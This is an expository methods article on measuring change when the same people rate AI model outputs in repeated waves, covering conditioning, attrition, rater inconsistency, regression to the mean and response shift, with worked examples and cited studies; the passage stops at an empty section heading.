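# Repeated human ratings of model outputs: separating real change from conditioning and attrition

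## What changes when the same people rate model outputs twice

Developers of AI models rely on people, called raters, to read the models' outputs, such as answers, summaries or pieces of code, and record how good they are. Developers often go back to the same raters, for instance after training a new version of the model or rewriting the guidelines that tell raters what counts as a good answer. A panel is a group of people whom a developer asks to rate outputs on more than one occasion, and each occasion is a wave. The intervention is whatever the developer changes between waves (the model, the guidelines, the interface or the raters' training).

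The difference between two waves of ratings usually combines the effect of the intervention with other changes. People score the same answer differently on different days, the experience of rating can alter later ratings, and some raters never come back. Pollsters faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Longitudinal Surveys*, a handbook chapter on surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, Hillygus and Snell (2015) quote Lazarsfeld, who worked on one of the earliest election panels. He remarked in 1940 that the big unsolved problem was whether repeated interviews would in themselves influence people's opinions.

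The comparison with surveys holds because a rating is a measurement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that developers should treat annotation tasks as measurement, including choosing the better of two AI responses. Measurement theory separates reliability, which is whether a repeat would give the same result, from validity, which is whether the result is correct. Asking the same people twice provides evidence mainly about reliability, since a panel that misreads the guidelines both times can still give identical ratings.

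### Scores and choices

Human feedback on outputs comes in two main forms. A score rates a single output on a scale, such as 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt side by side and picks the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better it is, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner before training on it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, describes weaknesses of each form that plausibly apply to people too. Two raters can agree about an answer and still give it different scores, so scores are hard to compare across raters. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, but they are more prone to bias towards the longer answer or towards one position on the screen, and they can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

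Developers use both forms to evaluate models, by comparing average scores or by counting how often one model's output beats another's. They also use choices to train models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes how developers collect choices, fit a reward model to predict which output people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get a high predicted reward. The usual reward model gives each output a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). The probability is 50% when the two numbers are equal and about 73% when A's is one point higher.

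That formula uses only the difference between the two numbers, so a rater who becomes harsher towards every output by the same amount will give lower scores but make the same choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found roughly this pattern on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote. They analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Visitors could vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", which is an absolute verdict because it depends on the voter's standard of what is acceptable. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. Among the votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share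 showed no trend in 2024. A developer who tracked only absolute verdicts would therefore have seen an apparent decline in models that had not changed.

### The same raters again, or new ones each time

A developer who wants to measure change can re-test the same panel of raters or draw new raters from the same population at every wave. Survey researchers call the second design a repeated cross-section. Election tracking polls are a familiar example. Hillygus and Snell show that such polls miss changes in who is undecided. The polls typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any point in a US campaign, but panels show that it is not always the same 5%.

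Suppose the average score stays at 5.0 after a revision of the guidelines. It may be that no rater's scores changed, or that half the raters went up by a point and the other half went down by a point, which would be a serious matter for anyone training a model on their judgements. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a panel, which uses the same raters at each wave, but not with a repeated cross-section, which uses new raters each time, because then nobody has two ratings to compare. A panel also allows an estimate of test–retest reliability, the correlation between two ratings of the same thing by the same raters when nothing relevant has changed. The advantages of a repeated cross-section are that it includes people who have recently joined the population and that its raters have not taken part in an earlier wave.

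Teams that write guidelines routinely re-test. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts annotate again after each revision. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators relabelled ImageNet, a standard collection of images, while the guidelines were still changing, then went back over finished images with the final version. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), annotators labelled the same passages of peer reviews under successive guidelines, and then a newly hired group that had not helped write the guidelines did the same. The new group's agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.32 under the first guidelines to 0.36 and then 0.48. This suggests the guidelines improved, but the new group seems to have labelled the same passages under each version in turn,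 so it had some practice by the end.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, in the more widely used datasets of ratings for training models, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Without repeat ratings, developers can't directly tell a settled judgement from a passing one.

Arena's log is large enough for both designs. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. Taken alone, that rise might be an effect of having voted many times. But the share on voters' first recorded votes also rose, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived, and repeated voting can hardly explain that. The evidence is good but imperfect, because the log identifies voters by network address, so a returning visitor on a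 new connection looks like a newcomer.

Many real evaluations fall between the two designs, with some raters staying and others joining. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in roughly fortnightly batches. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May 2026, when a stricter colleague joined and took about half of each batch. The two differed by 0.79 standard deviations on batches they both scored, so his arrival would lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent had not changed. The raw trend did flatten. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

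The adjustment was possible because the original reviewer scored every batch. It also assumes that each reviewer's severity (how low they score outputs of a given quality, on average) stayed constant, but severity may change in reviewers who return over several waves.

### Five sources of a difference

When a panel rates twice, the difference between waves can come from different outputs, genuine change, conditioning, attrition or random inconsistency, in any combination.

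Studies often change the outputs between waves on purpose, for example to test whether a new model is better. But when a study is about the raters, different outputs make changes in the ratings harder to interpret. Using the same product at each wave doesn't prevent this, because companies update models without changing the product name. Researchers can instead include anchor outputs, which are fixed texts that the panel rates again at every wave. Any change in the ratings of these texts must come from something other than the texts.

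Genuine change is a lasting change in how raters judge the same output, one that would have occurred even if they had not rated before. A project may cause it deliberately by revising its guidelines, or it may come from outside the project. For example, Chen and colleagues think Arena's voters became harder to please because AI products in general kept improving.

Conditioning is the effect that rating in earlier waves has on a person's later ratings. A rater may remember a previous score and repeat it, or may have learned from the first round what a really bad answer looks like. Surveys can change behaviour as well as answers. Hillygus and Snell cite a study in which asking mothers about their children's immunisations led to more vaccinations. Much less is known about conditioning in ratings of model outputs, and Lambert lists how repetitive labelling affects a person's preferences as one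 of the field's open questions.

Attrition is the loss of raters between waves, whether they leave or the developer removes them. One American election panel with monthly interviews lost 36% of its members in under a year, according to Hillygus and Snell. Attrition shifts an average when the raters lost differ from those who stay, and in a small panel a few departures are enough. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports four waves of interviews about AI in museums, during which the panel shrank from 23 people to 19. Both of its collection researchers withdrew, one of them a strong opponent of the technology. According to the study, their absence may have made resistance appear to soften, and the yearly interviews may have changed how the remaining participants talked about AI.

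That leaves random inconsistency, the variation in a person's ratings that doesn't come from any lasting change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between identical pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such swings mostly cancel out in the average of a large panel, but not in any one rater's record.

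### One dataset, three changes

In this constructed example, the apparent change in ratings depends on which groups are compared. At wave 1, a developer asks 1,000 raters to score a fixed set of outputs on a 7-point scale, and the average is 5.0. The developer then revises the guidelines and invites everyone back to score the same outputs at wave 2. The 600 who return, called stayers, now average 5.6. At wave 1, these same 600 people averaged 5.3, and the 400 who left averaged 4.55. The developer also recruits fresh raters (survey researchers call them a refreshment sample), who are drawn from the same population and rate for the first time at wave 2. They work under the revised guidelines and average 5.1.

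| Group | Mean at wave 1 | Mean at wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel (1,000) | 5.0 | – |
| Stayers (600) | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Leavers (400) | 4.55 | – |
| Fresh raters | – | 5.1 |

The wave-1 figures are consistent, since 600 raters at 5.3 and 400 at 4.55 average exactly 5.0. The outputs are the same throughout, so they cannot explain any difference in ratings. This example ignores sampling error, which a real analysis would have to account for.

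Comparing the average at each wave, as a dashboard would, gives 5.6 − 5.0 = +0.6. This measures only how far the panel's recorded average moved. The second average covers 600 of the original 1,000 people, and those 600 had already given higher scores than the others at the first wave. If they had all repeated their earlier scores exactly, the average would still have risen from 5.0 to 5.3.

Restricting the comparison to the stayers gives 5.6 − 5.3 = +0.3. This figure measures how much scores changed among the people who came back, which matters to a developer who plans to keep working with them. Studies often report it. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), for example, surveyed 175 employees of a state transport department before a trial of AI tools and based its analysis on the 133 who also answered afterwards. It compared the first-wave answers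 of those 133 with those of the dropouts to see whether the two groups had differed. In the constructed example, that check would show that the leavers had started 0.75 points below the stayers, but not how the leavers would have responded to the new guidelines. The +0.3 also does not separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of having scored the same outputs before.

Comparing the fresh raters at wave 2 with the original 1,000 at wave 1 gives a third difference, 5.1 − 5.0 = +0.1. Both groups were rating for the first time, so this measures how differently first-time raters score these outputs at the second wave, under the revised guidelines, than at the first. A developer about to hire new raters needs this comparison. It doesn't measure how individuals change, though, and raters who had to unlearn the old guidelines might respond differently from fresh raters.

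All three subtractions are correct, and they also work for pairwise choices, with the share of wins in place of the average score. The mistake is to take the answer to one question as the answer to another. Suppose that at wave 2 the stayers give the old model's outputs 5.6 and a new model's outputs 5.5. The new model scored 0.1 points lower, but a developer who compared its 5.5 with the old model's 5.0 from wave 1 would see a half-point improvement.

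Average scores also differ within wave 2, by half a point between stayers and fresh raters, even though both groups score identical outputs under identical guidelines. The stayers have a tenure of two (the number of waves a rater has taken part in, counting the current one) and the fresh raters a tenure of one, so conditioning may contribute to the gap. Attrition may also contribute, because the stayers are the part of the original panel that chose to return. Hillygus and Snell caution that conditioning and attrition can be difficult to tell apart even with a refreshment sample, but here we can try because we also have the wave-1 scores of the people who left.

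## Random inconsistency and regression to the mean

Random inconsistency has little effect on the average of a large panel. But developers also look at individual raters to see whose judgement has shifted or who needs retraining, and in one rater's scores, random inconsistency can easily be mistaken for change.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

Within-rater agreement is the share of items on which a person gives the same answer on two occasions, and between-rater agreement is the share on which two people give the same answer. If one rater always prefers the longer response and another always prefers the shorter one, within-rater agreement is 100% for each and between-rater agreement is zero. Raters rarely agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers, though this can happen if revised guidelines lead everyone to switch together.

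In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other on four labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive or whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators labelled 50 items per task, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed everything. They repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than two different annotators matched (66.7%). Individual annotators repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless people can't account for the result. However, the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and ordinary items would probably give higher figures on both measures.

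Few researchers check whether raters give the same item the same rating twice. Abercrombie's team searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported within-rater agreement, over half of them about machine translation.

Raw percent agreement can be high by chance when one answer is very common. If a rater marks a random 95% of outputs as acceptable on each of two passes, the passes will match on an average of 90.5% of outputs (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

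For scores on a scale, the usual measure is test–retest reliability, which is a correlation and can differ greatly from agreement. If every rater becomes exactly one point harsher at the second wave, nobody repeats a score, so within-rater agreement is zero, but the correlation is still 1. Reliability can therefore be high even when the average has changed a lot.

All these figures depend on how long raters wait before rating an item again. After a few minutes, they may remember their earlier answers and look more consistent than they are. After several months, some may have changed their minds, and an analyst who assumes no change will count this as noise. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that varied the gap, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days, and consistency fell in both as the gap grew. Among the other papers that gave enough detail to tell, most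 repeated items within a single session.

### Reversals beneath a steady average

Suppose that 1,000 raters compare responses A and B, and about 60% choose A in each wave. It may be that 600 people always choose A and 400 always choose B, so nobody reverses. Or each rater may have a 60% chance of choosing A each time, independently of their earlier answer. The probability that a rater chooses A and then B, or B and then A, is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. About 480 people change their answer, but roughly 240 move in each direction, so the share choosing A typically shifts by only about two percentage points.

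These two panels call for different decisions. Raters in the first have firm, opposed preferences, so no single response will please everyone. Raters in the second have no firm preferences, so a developer who tailors a model to each rater's recorded choice will mostly be fitting noise.

A group can be evenly divided even when most of its members have a clear preference, because opposing preferences cancel out. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. For one pair, Patient A received 52.9% of all choices. Participants saw this pair up to 20 times, and on average each person gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. If they had tossed a coin each time, that average would have been about 60%, since the more frequent answer always makes up at least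 half.

### Kidney choices over repeated sessions

That pair came from the second of two small studies, in which people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 19 participants in the first study and the 52 in the second who had answered at least half of the questions. When one patient had the obviously stronger claim, participants made the same choice about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice roughly 10% to 15% of the time. Misclicks explain little of this, because participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases for the repeated pairs.

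In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with a much larger panel. They invited participants to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. The patients differed on eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' sides of the screen each time, to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four against four.

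Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four and 132 all five. Keswani's team analysed the 404. People who keep returning may be more careful than those who drop out, so an ordinary panel could well be less consistent than this one.

Participants departed from their own most frequent choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often on the harder pairs. Within-rater agreement compares two answers at a time, so these percentages are not directly comparable with it. Someone who departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time and judges the same pair twice will give two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At a departure rate of 6%, the figure is about 11%.

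The higher figure is close to the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people failed to repeat 32% of their preferences. There too, consistency seems to depend on how strong the first preference was. Participants preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. These rates come from 46 and 29 comparisons respectively, so the difference could be due to chance.

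The kidney studies offer stronger evidence. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and counted a pair as difficult when the two patients' weighted totals were nearly equal. Participants were less consistent on pairs that were difficult by their own weights, and also when they took longer to answer. Boerstler's team had also found that inconsistent answers were slower. On the evenly divided pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. So haste doesn't seem to be the main cause. Inconsistency on close calls is a problem for developers because these comparisons also reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one option to the other.

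### Noise or a change of mind

A count of reversals can't show whether a person is inconsistent or has changed their mind. Someone who chooses A five times and then B five times departs from a single consistent answer as often as someone who alternates between them. Keswani's team therefore also looked for changes in the rule behind the choices. For each person and session, they fitted a logistic model, which predicts the choice from the patients' features. They then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement.

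If a person follows the same rule throughout, with the same amount of random error each day, the models should agree equally well however far apart the sessions are. Instead, agreement declined as the gap grew, with a statistically significant but weak correlation of −0.12. The decline could reflect practice as well as the passage of time, because participants had practiced more by the later session.

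Models fitted to 60 choices also differ for purely statistical reasons. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants and 73.4% for models of two different people. They interpret the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people changed their rules. But the simulated participants made no random errors, so ordinary inconsistency could produce a gap too.

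Keswani and colleagues think that different people changed in different ways. They divided the participants into four groups, according to whether each person's answers to the repeated pairs were more or less stable than the median and whether their fitted model was more or less stable than the median.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | Participants | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
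| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little lasting change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Shifted the weight given to different features |

People who simplify their rule show the clearest of these patterns, but they may be tired or may have worked out what matters to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. The evidence for the last group is weaker than it looks, because the measure of shifting weights adds up the changes between sessions. It can therefore only rise, and errors in the fitted weights would push it up even for someone whose rule stayed the same.

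AI models trained on the choices made more errors in predicting participants whose answers were less stable. The researchers trained small neural networks on each participant's own answers and tested them on answers they had held back. In one version, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Noise alone could explain this, since no model can predict random choices.

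A constant level of noise would not make the errors grow over time, though. For the least stable group, models trained on one session became less accurate as they predicted later sessions further away. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions and just short of significant for the other (p = 0.06). Most plausibly, participants were inconsistent on close calls, and some also changed how they judged, whether through reflection, fatigue or practice.

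A developer can reduce noise by asking the question several times and averaging the answers. But if people have changed their minds for good, averaging would mix outdated views with current ones, so it would make more sense to give recent answers more weight.

### One expert over ten months

Expertise doesn't necessarily make people consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a single expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as exchange or disruption. The expert labelled each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between these rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments begin, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the inconsistency.

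Many of the changes were orderly. In two of the three myths, the expert began the same function one step earlier or later than before about twice as often as chance would predict. A kappa calculated line by line counts every line between the two starting points as a disagreement, even though the two readings are much alike. Shvets designed the test after noticing this pattern in the data, and one person can't represent experts in general. Still, the gap between the two kappas suggests that if raters mark both where a response goes wrong and what kind of error it is, the developer should check the consistency of each separately.

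### How far one rater has to move

With an estimate of reliability, a developer can calculate how much one rater's score must change before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Suppose raters score a fixed set of outputs from 0 to 100, and the developer records each rater's average. These averages have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters and a test–retest reliability of 0.6.

The standard approach treats each recorded score as a stable level plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance that comes from differences in the stable levels, so here the remaining 40% is error. The typical size of the error is the standard error of measurement:

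SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.4 ≈ 6.3 points

A change between waves contains two such errors, one from each wave. If they are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the change is 6.3 × √2 ≈ 8.9 points. About 95% of purely random changes fall within ±1.96 times this value, so a rater's score has to change by more than about 17.5 points to fall outside that range.

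The reliable change index expresses the same test as a single number. It is the second score minus the first, divided by SEM × √2, and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. Clinical psychologists use it to judge whether an individual patient has improved. A rater who drops from 70 to 58 has an index of about −1.3, so the 12-point drop is unremarkable with measurements this noisy.

| Test–retest reliability | SEM (points) | Change needed to leave the 95% band (points) |
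|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

(The standard deviation is 10 points in every row.)

Asking for more ratings can narrow the band. If each rater scored four times as many outputs, and the errors on different outputs were independent, the band in our example would shrink by half, to about 8.8 points. More ratings wouldn't remove the error from a bad mood that affects the whole session.

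Averaging over raters narrows the band even more. For the average change in a panel of 100 people, the band is 17.5 / √100, or about 1.8 points. A three-point shift in the panel's average would be good evidence that something had changed, even if no individual had moved far enough to stand out. It would not show what had changed, because conditioning can also shift an average.

Among 1,000 raters who haven't changed, about 50 will fall outside the index's band by chance, and a rater who stays inside it may still have changed by a smaller amount. The calculation also assumes that all raters are equally inconsistent. The kidney studies suggest otherwise, so a single band will be too narrow for erratic raters and too wide for steady ones. The reliability figure also has to come from a period without relevant change. If a developer estimates it from waves before and after a guideline revision,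 real differences in how raters responded to the revision will count as noise and make the band too wide.

### Regression to the mean

The noise band applies unless the developer chose the rater because of their first score. In that case, the second score will tend to be closer to the average, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that a developer checks how often each rater agrees with an expert's answers. The average is 75%, and the test–retest reliability is again 0.6. The developer sends the raters who scored 60% for retraining. If the average and spread of scores stay the same, and the relation between the two scores is linear, the expected second score is:

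average + reliability × (first score − average) = 75 + 0.6 × (60 − 75) = 66%

So these raters should improve by six points without any training. Some people score 60% because they are weak raters, and others because they had a bad day or got unusually hard items. By choosing low scorers, the developer has selected a disproportionate number of unlucky raters, whose bad luck is unlikely to recur. Of their 15-point shortfall from the average, nine points reflect a lasting difference and six reflect luck.

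If the raters score 70% after training, the developer might announce a gain of ten points, but only four of those exceed what regression predicts, and even these may come from practice rather than the training. By the same calculation, raters who scored 90% should score 84% next time, and someone who had just praised them might mistake the drop for complacency.

The overall spread of scores doesn't shrink when low scorers rise and high scorers fall, because other raters have their own good and bad days and replace them at the extremes. The effect also appears in reverse, from the second test to the first. Raters who score 60% on the second test will have averaged 66% on the first, which shows that the effect comes from selecting people by a noisy score, not from any process that improves weak raters.

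Output scores also regress to the mean. If a developer picks the lowest-scoring responses and has the same panel rate them again, their average will usually rise, because some of them scored low only by chance. The highest-scoring response out of a thousand will probably score lower the second time.

The developer can avoid the problem by using one test to choose raters and another to measure their starting point. In the example, the chosen raters would average about 66% on a second test before the training, and regression would not explain any improvement beyond that. The developer could also train a random half of the low scorers and compare them with the rest, which would account for practice as well.

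## Genuine change of judgement and change of standard

Suppose a rater gives an answer 6 out of 7 in March, then 4 in June and every time after that. Random inconsistency is unlikely to explain a drop that lasts. The rater may think less of the answer than before, but the same ratings could also result if her opinion of it hasn't changed and she has become harder to please, or if she now takes "helpful" to mean something else.

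### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager named these three possibilities in 1976, in research on how organisations change. In alpha change, the rater's opinion of the answer has fallen but the scale is constant, so a 4 still means what it did before. In beta change, the rater has recalibrated the scale, so an answer of the same perceived quality gets a different number. In gamma change, the rater has redefined the concept being rated. If "helpful" meant one thing in March and another in June, the difference between the two scores doesn't measure anything. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* equates alpha change with real change, and requires ruling out the other two before accepting it.

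Researchers in education and health developed the same idea under the name response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they said the course had helped them. Howard's team suggested that the participants had started to judge themselves by a different standard.

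Later researchers split response shift into recalibration (beta change), reconceptualisation (gamma change) and reprioritisation, in which the parts of a concept stay the same but their importance changes. Vanier and colleagues illustrate recalibration with a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After suffering renal colic, which is far worse, the patient rates the same back pain at 3.

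Vanier's team now treat the three as explanations of how response shift happens. They define response shift as a gap between observed change (the change in scores) and target change (the change in what the scores should measure). For a patient, the target is health, which can improve or decline. An anchor output stays the same, so the target has to be the rater's opinion of it.

### Four raters

| What happened | Kind of change | Genuine change? |
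|---|---|---|
| The rater learns that the answer was false | Alpha | Yes |
| New guidelines redefine "helpful" | Gamma | Yes |
| The rater has seen better models and scores an old answer lower | Beta | Yes, if she saw them outside the panel |
| The rater is tired and uses only the middle of the scale | None of the three | No |

Beta and gamma change can both count as genuine if they last and don't come from having rated before. The purpose of the rating determines whether a developer should act on the new score or correct for the change.

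A rater who changes her score after learning that an answer was false has a good reason to do so. Her second score is better for training a model to give true answers, but her first may better predict how satisfied users will be just after reading, because most of them won't know about the error either. If she looked up the facts only because the first wave had made her curious, the change is conditioning.

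When guidelines redefine "helpful", the developer wants scores to change, so it would be a mistake to plot the waves from before and after on one trend line and conclude that the answers got worse. Some raters may also keep applying their own definition, and a consistency check won't catch them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

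The hardest case is a rater who has seen better models. A developer should correct for her new standard when checking whether the old model has deteriorated, but not when deciding whether to keep offering it, since customers have seen better models too. If she saw the better answers in an earlier wave of the same panel, though, her new standard is a result of conditioning, and other customers may not share it.

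Fatigue doesn't count as a change of standard, because it passes. Vanier and colleagues class a habit of choosing the midpoint as response bias, since it is unrelated to the question's content. A tired rater's scores can still look like beta change. If she moves every score halfway towards 4 on a 7-point scale, a 7 becomes 5.5 and a 1 becomes 2.5. A set of outputs that averaged 5.0 will now average 4.5, so she seems half a point harsher even though she gives the worst outputs higher scores than before. A developer can usually spot this by looking at the spread of scores as well as the average, and checking whether the spread recovers the next morning.

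### The then-test

Howard's team measured recalibration with a then-test, in which people rated their earlier state a second time, right after the final questionnaire. The final score minus the then-test score gives the change by their current standard, and the then-test score minus the original score gives the recalibration.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thought the 8 should have been a 6. His score improved by three points, but by his later standard the improvement was one point, and the other two points come from recalibration.

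The calculation assumes that he remembers his earlier pain. *Critical examination of current response shift methods and proposal for advancing new methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists several other reasons why a then-test might differ from the original score. People may want to please the researcher or justify the effort they put in. They may also infer their past state from how they feel now and how much they expect to have changed. A rater who believes her training worked may therefore decide that her earlier ratings were poor, even if they were good.

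With AI outputs, developers can avoid much of the memory problem by showing the old answer again. If the same rater scores old and new answers in one sitting, she will probably apply one standard to both. But this doesn't show why the old answer's score has changed since the first wave. A rater will mark the answer down if she has learned that it is false, but also if she has become harder to please. To separate these two causes, developers would have to ask each rater to recall her first impression and score it by her current standard, which again relies on memory.

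### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary case, such as a patient with a particular set of symptoms. Participants rate it at every wave, and because the description never changes, a change in its rating suggests a change of standard. A panel that rates AI models can use anchor outputs in the same way, rating the same fixed outputs at every wave. If the anchors and the live outputs both fall by 0.4 points, the drop is probably due to harsher raters rather than a worse model.

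This works only if raters apply the same standard to the anchors as to everything else. Sébille and colleagues warn that people's ratings of vignettes outside their experience can change for irrelevant reasons. Similarly, a developer who uses short, easy questions as anchors may learn little about how raters judge long pieces of code. Raters may also discover an error in an anchor, and its score will then fall through alpha change.

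An average over the anchors can also hide a change of criteria. Suppose half of them are accurate but curt, the other half are friendly but vague, and raters begin to care more about tone. The curt answers might lose half a point and the friendly ones gain half a point, leaving the average unchanged. Shifts can also cancel out if half the raters become harsher and the other half more lenient. According to Sébille's team, most methods for detecting response shift assume that the majority of people shift in the same direction.

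### Tests of measurement invariance

When raters answer several questions about each output, such as how accurate, clear and relevant it is, researchers can test whether the answers still relate to each other as they did before. The usual model is:

score on a question = intercept + loading × overall quality + error

Overall quality is a latent variable, which the statistical model infers from all the answers together. A question's loading is how strongly it reflects overall quality, and its intercept is the expected score when overall quality is zero on the model's scale. Researchers estimate the model at both waves and check whether the loadings and intercepts have changed. According to Sébille and colleagues, a change in an intercept suggests recalibration by a constant amount, and a change in a loading suggests reprioritisation. If a question starts or stops reflecting overall quality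 at all, this suggests reconceptualisation. A change in the size of the errors suggests that people have stretched or compressed the scale.

*Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement* describes patients with high blood pressure who attended a four-week programme. Afterwards they reported better social functioning than their general mental health would predict, and the researchers attributed the higher intercept to recalibration, a change in the standard patients use to rate themselves. But the programme might have improved the patients' social lives. Sébille's team make a similar point about painkillers that relieve only acute pain. The score for acute pain will fall further than the scores for other kinds of pain, so the test will suggest a change of standard when the pain itself has changed.

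With AI outputs, the test can flag response shift that hasn't occurred or miss response shift that has. If raters learn that some answers were false, accuracy scores will fall while clarity scores hold steady, and the test may classify a justified change of mind as response shift. If raters instead become harsher on every question to the same degree, the relations between questions stay the same and the test registers a fall in quality. The method can detect a shift in some questions only if most questions stay stable.

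An intervention may change people's standards. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which this recalibration made them look more depressed after treatment than they would have by their original standard. The effect was larger after psychotherapy than after medication, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. Comparing raters who took a training course with raters who didn't could mislead a developer in the same way.

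*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies and found response shift in 793 of the 4,868 effects they examined (16%), which is more than false alarms alone should produce. At the study level, 130 of the 150 (87%) detected response shift, but this figure overstates how common it is because the studies tested for about 32 effects each on average. With 32 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, a study would find at least one effect 81% of the time even if there were none. The typical recalibration was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If raters of AI outputs shift by a similar amount, the shift could easily be as large as the difference between two versions of a model.

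### What pairwise choices remove

Pairwise choices cancel any harshness that applies equally to both outputs, but a change in the rater's criteria can still alter them. Suppose answer A has 6 points for accuracy and 3 for warmth, while B has 4 and 6. A rater who weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3 values A at 5.1 and B at 4.6. If those totals serve as the rewards in the formula from the first section, she chooses A 62% of the time. If her weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, A is worth 4.2 and B 5.2, and she chooses A 27% of the time.

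A log of choices would show that she now prefers B more often, but not whether she has changed how she weighs different qualities or noticed a mistake in A. The developer could find out by testing her on pairs that differ in only one respect. Replacing scores with choices halfway through a study would be a mistake, because the format can affect the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher rating.

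### Conversations rated again two days later

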